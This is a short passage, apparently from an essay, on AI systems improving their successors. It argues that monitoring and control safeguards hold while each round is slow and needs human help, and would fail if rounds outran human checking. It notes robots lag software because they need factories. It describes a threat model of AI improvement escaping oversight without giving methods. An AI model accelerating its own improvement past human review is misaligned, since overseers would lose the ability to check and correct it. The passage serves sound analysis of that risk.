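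Machines that improve their successors are therefore a new pathway, although people remain part of the loop, much as Butler described. Existing safeguards, such as monitoring and control over computers, can still work while each round of improvement takes months and needs human help. They would fail if the rounds became too fast for people to check. As of late 2026, the measurements suggest that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself. Robots are further from a self-sustaining loop than software is because they need factories.
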